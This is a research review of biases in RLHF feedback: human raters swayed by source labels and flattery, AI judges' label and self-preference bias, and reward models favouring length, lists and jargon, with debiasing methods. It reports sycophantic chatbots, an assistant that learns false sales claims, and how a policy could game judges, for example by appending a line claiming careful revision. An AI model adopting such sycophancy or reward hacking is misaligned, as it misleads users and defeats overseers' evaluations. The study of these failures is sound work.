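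The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compared different things. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. They note that people often read neutral replies as approving. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a supportive chatbot with an even more supportive one. If people like support up to a point, ratings will rise between disapproval and mild approval and then level off. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already be close to that point.

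The situations also differed. Someone asking whether they wronged a friend has their self-image at stake. The other experiment paid a bonus for good choices on many of its decisions, which gave participants a reason to want useful arguments. They could also try both chatbots during the session, while each of Cheng and colleagues' participants used only one version.

If ratings do level off, a policy would gain little reward by becoming more sycophantic than current chatbots. But it could still get lower ratings for telling users when they were in the wrong, so the same ratings would make existing sycophancy hard to remove.

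### Hiding the source and shuffling the order

Hiding a source label removes that cue, but raters may still guess who wrote the text. Todasco and Cesare's readers estimated that a story took 148 minutes to write if it was labeled as human-written, 6 minutes if it was labeled as AI-written and 75 minutes if it had no label. Readers who assumed more effort also tended to enjoy the story more, although enjoying it may have led them to assume more effort.

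Readers use style to guess whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found the AI-written text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but tended to assume that the more readable text was human. Feedback on their guesses reduced this error. A rater who reads the same models' answers every day could learn to recognize them without labels, and might then favor one model out of habit. Wrong guesses can also affect preferences. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg found that readers preferred AI-written stories, particularly when they mistakenly believed that a person had written them.

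Randomising the order of two answers prevents either from having a systematic advantage, but it doesn't stop raters from favouring a position. Suppose answer A leads by 1 in quality on a log-odds scale, and being shown first adds 0.5. A then wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. The average is 72%, almost the same as the 73% that A would win if order had no effect. If being first adds 2 instead, the average falls to 61%, so a strong position effect still obscures much of the information about quality. Randomising also doesn't reduce the effect of cues in the text, which stay with the answer wherever it appears.

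### Separate ratings and written reasons

Some rating schemes ask for separate scores for properties such as correctness, relevance and style. A developer can then give correctness the weight it deserves, even if raters would underweight it in an overall score. But a cue can also affect the separate scores. Nahar and colleagues asked specifically about logical accuracy, and the human label still raised the scores of fallacious comments. Raj, Berg and Seamans asked some readers to judge a text as art and others to judge qualities such as coherence and logic. Both groups marked it down when they believed an AI had written it, as Dolan describes.

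Scores on different criteria may also not be independent. Todasco and Cesare asked raters to score stories on creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a set of questions move together, was 0.918 for the four ratings, implying an average correlation of about 0.74. Good stories may be both original and enjoyable, but a rater's general liking for a text can also raise every score.

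Requiring raters to explain their verdicts makes them point to something in the answer, and a supervisor can check whether it is there. But the explanation may not reveal a cue that influenced the rater. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only echoed their views. Haverals and Martin, who tested people and language models, report that labels led evaluators to reverse their criteria, so that the same feature counted in favor of a passage under one label and against it under another. An evaluator's explanation can therefore cite a real feature of the text and still depend on the label. Neither experiment tested whether requiring reasons improves the ratings.

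### Choosing different raters

Experts can recognise errors that other raters miss, and they sometimes have different standards. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had readers compare excerpts by trained writers with excerpts by AI models, without telling them which was which. All the excerpts were in the styles of award-winning authors. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) reports that many everyday readers preferred the AI's writing when experts did not, but that experts often preferred it too once the AI had trained on the authors' books. A developer who relied on everyday readers would have missed a difference that experts could see.

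Experts still lean toward famous names, as the reviewers of the finance paper did. Experts are also scarce, and Lambert writes that developers have to book raters for mathematics and coding weeks in advance.

Another option is to have one person write the prompt and someone else rate the answers, so that the rater isn't the person being flattered. Lambert lists this as an open question and credits the idea to John Schulman, who helped develop RLHF. It would be impractical for long conversations, where the person chatting has to choose an answer before continuing. It also wouldn't help when the rater shares the user's mistake or can't recognise it, as sometimes happened in Sharma and colleagues' experiment.

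### Giving raters a model's critique

Critiques can point raters to errors they would otherwise miss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) showed raters model-written critiques of summaries, and the raters found about 50% more flaws than they did without help. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried a similar approach on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. People working with a model trained to write critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

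Both experiments measured how many errors people found, which is where inattentive raters need the most help. They don't show that a critique reduces a rater's liking for a confident tone or a familiar format. A critique can also introduce bias. If the critic writes more about one answer's flaws than the other's, the rater may assume the answer with the longer list is worse. If the critic and the policy come from the same base model, the critic may overlook the errors the policy makes.

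### Rating after the consequences are known

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed delaying the rating until the user has seen how the advice turned out. Their main example is a shopping assistant that knows each product's features when the customer does not. A customer who wants an 8K television will be pleased to hear that the shop has one, and may give the assistant a high rating. If the claim was false, the customer finds out only after buying the television.

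Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulated them during training. A language model played the customer, chose a product, was told whether it met the customer's requirement, and only then compared the assistants' service. This information came from the actual list of features, so the assistant could not improve the outcome by making false claims.

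They trained one assistant on immediate feedback and another on this hindsight feedback, both from simulated customers. They then tested the assistants on 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. Utility in the table is −1 if the customer bought a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price they paid, so the best result is 1.

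| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two assistants similar satisfaction ratings right after the chat, although one had served its users much worse. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, these first ratings did not correlate significantly with utility.

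The method depends on someone observing the relevant outcome. A shopper can check a television's resolution, but a student may never discover that an essay contains a false date. If a chatbot encourages someone not to apologise, that person will not see how an apology would have turned out. Outcomes also depend on luck, so good advice can earn a poor rating. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with long chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations. Their training feedback came entirely from a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with hindsight ratings from people.

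### From paid participants to working raters

Random assignment is the main strength of these experiments. If two groups read the same text under different labels and rate it differently, the difference is due to the label or to chance. The experiments therefore show that people can respond to these cues, but they are a poor guide to how strongly raters respond on the job.

Participants in short online studies have little reason to concentrate. In Todasco and Cesare's study, the typical participant finished in about five minutes and was paid two dollars. The researchers excluded 43 of the original 300 participants, as planned, because they couldn't correctly recall the author label. Excluding such people helps a study measure how a label affects those who notice it, but can overstate the effect on everyone who sees it.

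Professional raters work under different conditions. Lambert says a typical contract lasts about six weeks, with detailed instructions and weekly deliveries. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and developers often discard much of the early data. This practice could teach raters to ignore length or flattery, but it could also teach them to recognise each model's style or to save time by relying on formatting. A five-minute study can't determine which of these happens. The peer-review experiment is closer to real work because its participants were specialists doing a familiar job, but it concerned only one paper.

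The results may also be out of date, because Raj, Berg and Seamans collected their data between March 2023 and June 2024, and readers' attitudes to AI writing may have changed since then. Outsiders can't easily check what happens in current training data. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. Developers can run the missing experiment by mixing unmarked counterfactual pairs into their raters' ordinary batches and repeating the test as the raters gain experience.

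## Experiments on AI judges shown the same text under different labels

An AI judge keeps no memory between calls, so a researcher can have it mark the same text hundreds of times under different labels. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) collected 10,944 marks this way for about $36. Popov, of Cardiff University, had written the four texts without AI: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a model answer to an exam question and an extract from a popular book. Three judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) marked the quality of the writing out of ten.

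Only the filename changed, and it was either plain ("Document") or named a person (Sergey or Chen) or a chatbot (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) as the source. Compared with the average mark under the plain and Sergey filenames, the chatbot filenames changed the mark by −0.09 points for the GPT judge, +0.12 for the Claude judge and −0.20 for the Gemini judge.

Claude's positive figure looks like a preference for AI authors, but it comes from including the plain filename in the comparison. Popov's contrasts also imply an effect for each kind of name relative to the plain filename alone:

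| Judge | Sergey | Chen | Chatbot names (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.16 |

Claude gave its lowest marks to files with no name, and raised its marks by the same amount whether the name was Sergey or a chatbot's. The other two judges gave higher marks to files with human names than to files with chatbot names.

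These averages are small, but the differences within a single document were larger. The book extract's mark changed by 0.39 points for GPT, 0.68 for Gemini and 0.85 for Claude between its best and worst filenames. Claude's 0.85-point change is 44% of the gap between its average marks for the best and worst documents.

### Persistent and document-specific bias

The averages are small partly because effects on different documents cancel. When a document was labelled with Claude's name instead of a rival chatbot's, the Claude judge scored the book extract 0.56 points lower, the chess article 0.49 lower and the assignment 0.09 lower, but the exam answer 0.75 higher. The average effect is −0.10, which is close to the effect on the assignment but far from the other three. Chance can't explain the spread, because each judge marked every combination 152 times and the standard errors are 0.03 or less.

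Popov uses "persistent bias" for a label's average effect across documents and "document-specific bias" for the departures from that average. Four documents are too few to estimate the share of each well, so in a second study three AI models each wrote texts to the same 30 briefs. The same judges marked all 90 texts under eight filenames. Persistent bias accounted for 64% of the label-related variance in GPT's marks, 63% in Gemini's and 18% in Claude's, almost the same as the estimates from the human-written documents.

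A developer can measure persistent bias and subtract it, but subtracting an average leaves the part that varies by document. Giving both answers in a comparison the same label would cancel a fixed penalty, but the penalty can vary between texts. Gemini's penalty for chatbot names was 0.35 points on the book extract and 0.07 on the chess article, so putting a chatbot's name on both would change the gap between their scores by 0.28 points.

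### Nationalities and model names

Labels can have much larger effects when they suggest what the author is likely to believe. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated every statement under ten source conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Without a source, agreement averaged above 90% for nearly every pairing of judge and author. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four judges, with the largest drop, 6 points, for DeepSeek Reasoner. On international relations, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner and 14 for Grok 2, but by under 5 for the other two. Describing the author only as a person or a language model changed average agreement by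 less than a point.

The prompt asked the judges how much they agreed with a statement, not how well it was written or argued. DeepSeek Reasoner gave one statement in favor of Taiwanese sovereignty 85% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement about public healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the statement was attributed to an American. In these cases the judges seem to have rated how well the opinion fitted its supposed author. Popov, who asked about writing quality, found only a small penalty for the name Chen relative to Sergey, about 0.05 points from two judges and none from the third.

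Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, found larger shifts when the labels were names of AI models. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote short blog posts for the same ten titles, then judged all thirty posts. Gemini chose its own post as the best 45% of the time without names and 11% with the true names. When its posts carried Claude's name, it chose them 51% of the time. Across the experiment, false names moved votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12. The individual figures are uncertain because they rest on only ten titles.

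Haverals and Martin asked 13 language models to choose between a passage by Queneau and one by GPT-4, the same choice they gave human readers. The models chose GPT-4's passage 49% of the time without labels, 30% with correct labels and 64% with swapped labels. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the human label raised a passage's score by about 0.72 among the models, compared with 0.28 among people.

### Why the sizes differ

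Part of the difference between Popov's results and these comes from asking for marks instead of choices. The GPT judge's marks for a given document and filename usually stayed within 0.3 points of their average, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.15 for each mark and about 0.22 for the difference between two marks. In the table above, texts with Sergey's name lead those with a chatbot's by 0.15 on average. If two texts are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution, the one with Sergey's name would therefore get the higher mark about 76% of the time. Swapping the names would reduce that text's chance to 24%. A shift of 1.5% of the scale would thus change how often a text wins by about 50 percentage points, as much as the largest swing that Saraf and colleagues found. An average shift in marks that looks negligible to a developer can therefore strongly affect training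 on the winners of close comparisons.

The exact wording of a label may matter less than what it implies. Haverals and Martin replaced their original labels with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and separately tried "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human". Both versions produced a similar bias. But in *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) told models answering exam questions that a certain kind of person thought a given answer was correct, and found that the person's stated rank had a large effect. When the endorsed answer was wrong, a DeepSeek-R1 model's accuracy on medical questions fell by 2 percentage points if the endorser was a first-year medical student and by 36 if it was a board-certified physician. Grading a text is a different task, but an AI judge might react to credentials similarly.

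Newer models may be less biased. Of the 13 models Haverals and Martin tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most biased and Llama 4 Maverick the least, though it was still more biased than the human readers. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used one model to search for features that mislead another, and confirmed fewer biases in larger versions of Qwen2.5, with 48 in the smallest version tested, 27 in a medium one and 19 in the largest. Popov found smaller effects with much more recent judges, but that experiment also used different texts and asked for marks, so the smaller effects are not clear evidence of progress.

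The effect of labels also depends on the task. When Nahar and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the logic of news comments, no two source labels produced significantly different ratings, although the human label had made people much more lenient toward fallacies. A fallacy gives a judge something definite to look for, but a definite criterion doesn't always prevent label bias. One of Queneau's exercises bans the letter e, which GPT-4's version used nine times. The AI judges in Haverals and Martin's study chose this faulty version 29% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 64% when it was labeled as human. Among people, the share fell from 39% to 18% with the same change of label. These percentages come from fewer than 40 choices each, but they suggest that a checkable rule reduces label bias only if the judge checks it.

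The effect of a label can also depend on how the text reaches the judge. In a small follow-up, Popov had Claude Sonnet 5.5 mark the exam answer after receiving it in three different ways. Putting Claude's name in the filename added 0.69 points when the text arrived through an outside service, added 0.01 when another Claude model passed it on in a prompt, and subtracted 0.28 when the judge opened an uploaded file. Developers should therefore test how a judge responds to labels within the system where they plan to use it.

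### A judge's own style and its own label

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs by others. It is hard to measure because a judge's own outputs may be better. A model that gets a problem wrong is also likely to misjudge answers to it, so it may pick its own wrong answer by mistake rather than out of self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this effect. In one test on mathematics problems, the correction reduced measured self-preference from 29% to 4% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 47% to 19% for Qwen2.5 7B.

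To remove writing style, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and asked each to choose the 20 most useful for a story. The models then judged one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Each model's choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the selector 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

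Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average marks. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. Chae and colleagues excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same marks. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, they found an average gap of 0.003 points. With the two judges included, the gap was 0.18 points in a simpler statistical model, but the effect was not statistically significant in a model that let self-preference vary between judges.

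Chae and colleagues then paired selections that a judge had marked about equally and labeled each as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own selection" label raised the mark by 0.43 points relative to the other label, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges showed the effect, and most of them both raised marks for work labeled as their own and lowered marks for work labeled as another model's. In a follow-up on research proposals, the own-work label raised overall marks by 0.20 out of ten but lowered marks for feasibility by 0.12.

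Popov's second study kept the texts' original style and got nearly the opposite result. With the plain filename, the GPT judge scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than predicted from its general severity and the other judges' scores for those texts. Gemini scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than predicted, and Claude scored its own 0.28 points lower. Labeling these texts with the judge's own name instead of a rival's raised the score by only 0.02 points for GPT and 0.16 for Gemini, with no clear effect for Claude.

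One explanation is that a list of ingredients has no prose style for a judge to prefer, while "your own selection" tells the judge outright that the choice was its own. A judge can react to a filename containing "Claude" only if it connects that name with itself. A judge may also prefer its own family's style without recognising it, because similar training gave the models in that family similar standards.

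### The order of the answers

Position bias is a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. Saraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only the order of the answers could make a weaker model outrank a stronger one. The usual test is to run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, the developer can record a tie or discard the pair.

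Running both orders can recover information that randomising loses. In the earlier example of a strong position effect, where answer A leads by 1 on a log-odds scale and coming first adds 2, A won only 61% of the time under random ordering. A developer who runs both orders sees A win 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. These rates correspond to log-odds of 3 and −1, which average to A's true lead of 1, equivalent to a 73% chance of winning. The calculation requires the judge's probabilities, or enough repeated verdicts to estimate them, and it assumes that position always adds the same amount.

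The swap test can't detect a bias toward an author's name, because the name moves with the answer.

### Looking inside the judge

All of these experiments infer bias from changes in verdicts. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, also looked at the judges' internal activity. They tested seven judges on 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, using favorable and unfavorable versions of seven cues. Three cues changed the answer's length, tone or citations. The other four added a note without changing the answer. The table shows the average effect of these notes on Llama 3.1 8B's marks out of ten.

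| Subject of the note | Favorable version | Unfavorable version |
|---|---|---|
| Source (GPT-4 or GPT-2) | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Earlier reviewers' opinion | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author's social group | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| How carefully the answer was revised | +0.78 | −0.57 |

Every judge marked answers down for the unfavorable versions of the cues, by an average of 0.36 to 0.94 points across all seven. Favorable versions had little effect overall. The note about revision was an exception, which is worrying for training because a policy can easily add "This response has been carefully revised" to the end of its own answers.

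Xu and colleagues could inspect the internal workings of three of the judges, and they recorded the numbers each layer computed (its activations) just before the judge gave its mark. They compared activations with and without each cue and found that each cue tended to shift them in its own direction. Adding this shift to the activations while the judge read an unlabeled answer lowered the mark, as the cue itself would have, and subtracting it while the judge read a labeled answer brought the mark back close to normal. Random shifts of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. A different cue's shift had less than half the effect of the right one, so the directions overlap but don't just reflect a general tendency to give low marks.

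This shows that the shift is enough to change the mark. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the cue normally works only through that shift. They estimated the directions from cases where the cue had moved the mark by at least two points, so the directions may describe weaker effects less well.

A developer may be able to spot an unfair mark without a second version of the text. A simple predictor used only the activations to estimate whether the cue had lowered the mark by a point or more. On three benchmarks it hadn't seen, it ranked an affected case above an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. However, the test used the same seven kinds of cue as the training data, so the predictor might miss a new kind. It also can't be used on a judge available only through an online service.

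### Removing labels and instructing the judge

Deleting names and other metadata before the judge sees the text removes both persistent and document-specific label effects, and the developer doesn't have to measure either. Popov suggests scrambling metadata, and Saraf and colleagues recommend blind evaluation. But some systems reveal the author by design. Chae and colleagues point out that a model has this information when it critiques and revises its own draft.

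Deleting the label also leaves any cues in the writing. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tests whether small changes of wording can stop a judge from favoring its own wrong answers. The changes reduced this self-preference, but it returned when the researchers neutralized the style further. The judges could still recognize their own answers by the opinions in them. Removing that cue would mean changing what the answers say, which is what the judge is supposed to assess.

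Telling the judge to be more careful seems to help less. Xu and colleagues tried a strict prompt and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The strict prompt lowered the average mark for ordinary answers from about 8.5 to 5.5, but the penalties for unfavorable cues remained. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one that listed criteria. The detailed prompt also lowered marks but had little effect on the relative penalty for answers with added cues. Some of those penalties were deserved, since a false or irrelevant citation is a flaw. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the common instruction to ignore a named cue.

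### Averaging over several judges

Another remedy is to average the marks of judges from different companies. As with raters and reward models, this reduces only the errors that the judges don't share. Averaging four judges halves the typical size of their independent errors.

In Popov's study of human-written documents, chatbot names changed the three judges' marks by −0.09, +0.12 and −0.20, which partly cancelled out to an average of −0.06. In Popov's study of AI-written texts, the same judges gave texts with chatbot names lower marks than texts with human names, by 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 points. These differences average 0.12, so a panel would be no fairer than a single judge.

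Many label effects appear across different models. All 13 of Haverals and Martin's models favored text labeled as human-written, and all four of Germani and Spitale's judges agreed less with text when it was attributed to a Chinese author. Judges from different companies may have learned the same prejudices from similar training text, and Haverals and Martin suspect that preference data contributed.

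Self-preference is easier to dilute, because each judge favors a different author. If three judges each add 0.3 points to their own family's texts, the panel's average score rises by 0.1 for each family's texts. The bonus cancels when those families are compared with one another, but texts by a person or a fourth company's model end up 0.1 behind. In training, the answers being compared usually come from a single policy, so a fixed bonus for its family would also cancel. However, if the judges like a certain style, the policy could still raise its score by writing more like them.

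## Experiments on reward models: measuring and removing reliance on presentation

A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so researchers can edit an answer, score it again and know that the edit caused any change in the score. Editing one feature alone is hard, because a program that changes an answer's length, jargon or tone usually changes other things too.

### Rewriting an answer twice

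Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to cancel many of these unwanted changes. They tested it on film reviews, checking whether a reward model's score depends on whether a review starts with a vowel, which it shouldn't. They deliberately added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

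They then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. The typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, and ignoring the original, gives the right answer of zero. Over many texts, the estimate is

effect of a feature = average of [reward(rewrite with the feature) − reward(rewrite without it)]

where one of the two texts has been through the rewriter once and the other twice. Rewriting 25,000 reviews this way cost about $60.

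Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must change the reward by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Typo corrections meet the first assumption because GPT-4o makes them in both directions. Added facts may violate it, because the rewriter may add an example when lengthening an answer and remove one when shortening it. The two rewrites would then differ in content as well as length, as the earlier pair of answers about exercise did. No automatic check can determine whether a rewrite changed only the intended feature, so someone has to read the rewrites and judge.

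When Reber and colleagues applied the correction to several leading reward models, they found a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers had suggested. Part of the apparent length bias is a response to other features common in long answers.

### Five features of presentation

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to test five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many general claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they made pairs of answers to 100 questions and had three people judge each pair. They then compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges.

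They report two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree

The ideal skew for a reward model is the human skew rather than 50%, because people may have good reason to prefer a list. But a reward model can match the human skew and still disagree with people on many pairs. If the model and the public each preferred the flattering version half the time, but their choices were unrelated, their skews would be identical and they would disagree on half the pairs.

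The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. They disagreed on more than 50% of pairs for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. They disagreed on 40.6% for sycophancy, even though they chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. The general-purpose judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

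Disagreement was lowest for lists, at 12.6%, but this is weaker evidence that the reward models match human judgment than it seems, because the models and the human raters both nearly always preferred the list. If each had picked the list at random 90% of the time, they would have disagreed on only 18% of pairs.

Some of the measured disagreement is noise in the human verdicts. If 70% of people would prefer a certain answer, a majority of three raters will pick it only 78% of the time. A reward model that always chose the answer most people prefer would therefore still count as wrong in 22% of such pairs. Noise can't explain disagreement rates above 50%, though.

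Another weakness of skew is that it counts any lead, however small. A reward model that added 0.01 for jargon would have a skew of 100% on pairs that were otherwise equal. Skew shows which way a reward model leans, but a developer also needs to know how far it leans to predict how much this will matter when answers differ in quality.

### Where the preferences come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these leanings in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators had preferred it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, which corresponds to a bonus of only 0.18 in the Bradley–Terry formula, but even a slight imbalance is enough to decide a close comparison. On the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

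In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested how little biased data it takes to make a reward model favor a format. They started with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, after deleting every example that contained the format under study. They then added a few pairs in which the two answers were identical except that the preferred one had bold text or a list. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 new pairs of the same kind for each format, counting a tie as half a win.

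| Biased pairs added | Win rate of bold text | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest set had about 100 pairs. Such pairs have an unusually strong effect because their answers differ only in format, so the reward model can fit them only by rewarding the format. The rest of the data also had no examples of the format to counteract them. In ordinary data, where good and bad answers both contain lists, 100 pairs would probably have less effect.

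Deleting the format from the data was also only a partial solution. The reward model still slightly favored bold text even when its preference training data contained none. When Zhang and colleagues deleted all pairs that contained bold text or lists from a fuller dataset, they lost 57% of the pairs, and the reward model became less accurate in every area tested.

A reward model can also learn a bad rule and memorise the exceptions. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small model on 25 random subsets of a preference dataset, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and left out five times. They defined memorisation as

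(average probability of the right choice when the pair is in training) − (average probability when it is left out)

A value near zero means the model does equally well or equally badly on the pair whether or not the pair was in its training data. A high value means the model gets the pair right only after training on it.

In the two datasets studied, the reward models generalised easily to pairs in which people preferred the longer or more complex answer, but had to memorise pairs in which people preferred the simpler one. In one of the datasets, they also generalised to answers that complied with a request but memorised refusals. A reward model can therefore reach high accuracy on its training data while applying "longer is better" to new answers.

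Two of the strongest predictors of memorisation were related to how the datasets were assembled. One dataset contained answers from 21 language models, and the reward models learned which models' answers people tended to prefer. In the other, memorisation was high for participants from a second round of recruitment. Such patterns also appear in held-out examples from the same dataset, so they can inflate a reward model's test score. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on other groups of users and other models' answers.

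The researchers also found that models memorised easy pairs the most, in which users had a strong preference, although memorisation should be more necessary for subtle or disputed pairs. They suspect the cause is the Bradley–Terry objective, which keeps rewarding a model for widening a margin that is already large. They didn't edit the features of the pairs to see what changed, so these findings only show associations between those features and memorisation.

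### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Researchers who try to remove a bias from a reward model usually check for damage to the model with RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's score is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. The pairs fall into four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning.

A good RewardBench score is weak evidence that a reward model is unaffected by format or length. Zhang and colleagues found that in most categories, at most a few percent of pairs have bold text or a list in only one answer. Length varies more, but the overall score doesn't show its effect. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) split the pairs by length. FsfairX, a widely used reward model, was right 95% of the time when the better answer was longer and 78%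 when it was shorter.

Newer benchmarks include cases where presentation conflicts with quality. RM-Bench has an Easy set, in which the better answer also has the more polished style, and a Hard set, in which the worse answer does. The reward model FsfairX scored 88% on the Easy set and 50% on the Hard set. Another benchmark, reWordBench, changes the wording or adds irrelevant text without changing which answer is better. *HARVE* (2026) introduces 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 patterns of reward hacking, and reports severe failures on some patterns among the eight reward models tested.

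### Training on counterfactual data

The most direct fix is to add training pairs that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to exaggerate that feature, and kept it labeled as rejected. They then fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed, but the benefit was uneven.

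| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List structure | +4.7 |

The two features that got worse were those for which the reward models' skew was already at or below the human level. In every added pair, the rejected answer was the one with the feature, so training on these pairs led the reward models to penalise the feature. This helps when a reward model favours jargon too much, but it creates a new error when the model favours lists only about as much as people do.

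Training on ties avoids this problem, because the reward model learns to score the two answers equally. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made such pairs without rewriting anything, by borrowing answers from other prompts. An answer written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts tie. If the question is about tax, a bulleted recipe and a plain paragraph about gardening are equally useless, so a reward model that prefers the recipe must be responding to its format. The method doesn't require a list of cues in advance. It raised one reward model's RewardBench score from 80.6% to 84.2%.

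Liu and colleagues offer a proof that this training removes the influence of any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt. The argument treats that influence as the same for every prompt, and a reward model need not work that way. Imagine one that computes

reward = relevance × (quality + length)

Off-topic answers all tie because their relevance is zero, and any on-topic answer with a positive score beats them. This reward satisfies every added pair but still favors long answers when both are on topic. It could be corrected only by the original preference data, which contain the same bias toward length.

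Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combined ties with pairs that differ in quality. They had a language model list the features that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrite an answer to make one of them better or worse. These pairs teach the reward model what to respond to. But a rewrite that improves clarity may also change the length. Srivastava and colleagues therefore placed the same pairs under unrelated questions and labeled them as ties, so that the accidental differences would earn nothing. For a tie in which the two rewards differ by d, the training loss is

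−½ × [log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)]

This is lowest when d is 0, at 0.69, and rises to 0.81 when d is 1 and 1.13 when d is 2.

They also tried the obvious alternative, paraphrasing an answer and labeling the two versions a tie, but this helped less on RewardBench. They suggest that paraphrasing can accidentally change an answer's quality, which would make the tie label wrong. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for three versions of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B.

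| Training data | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| With answers from other prompts | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
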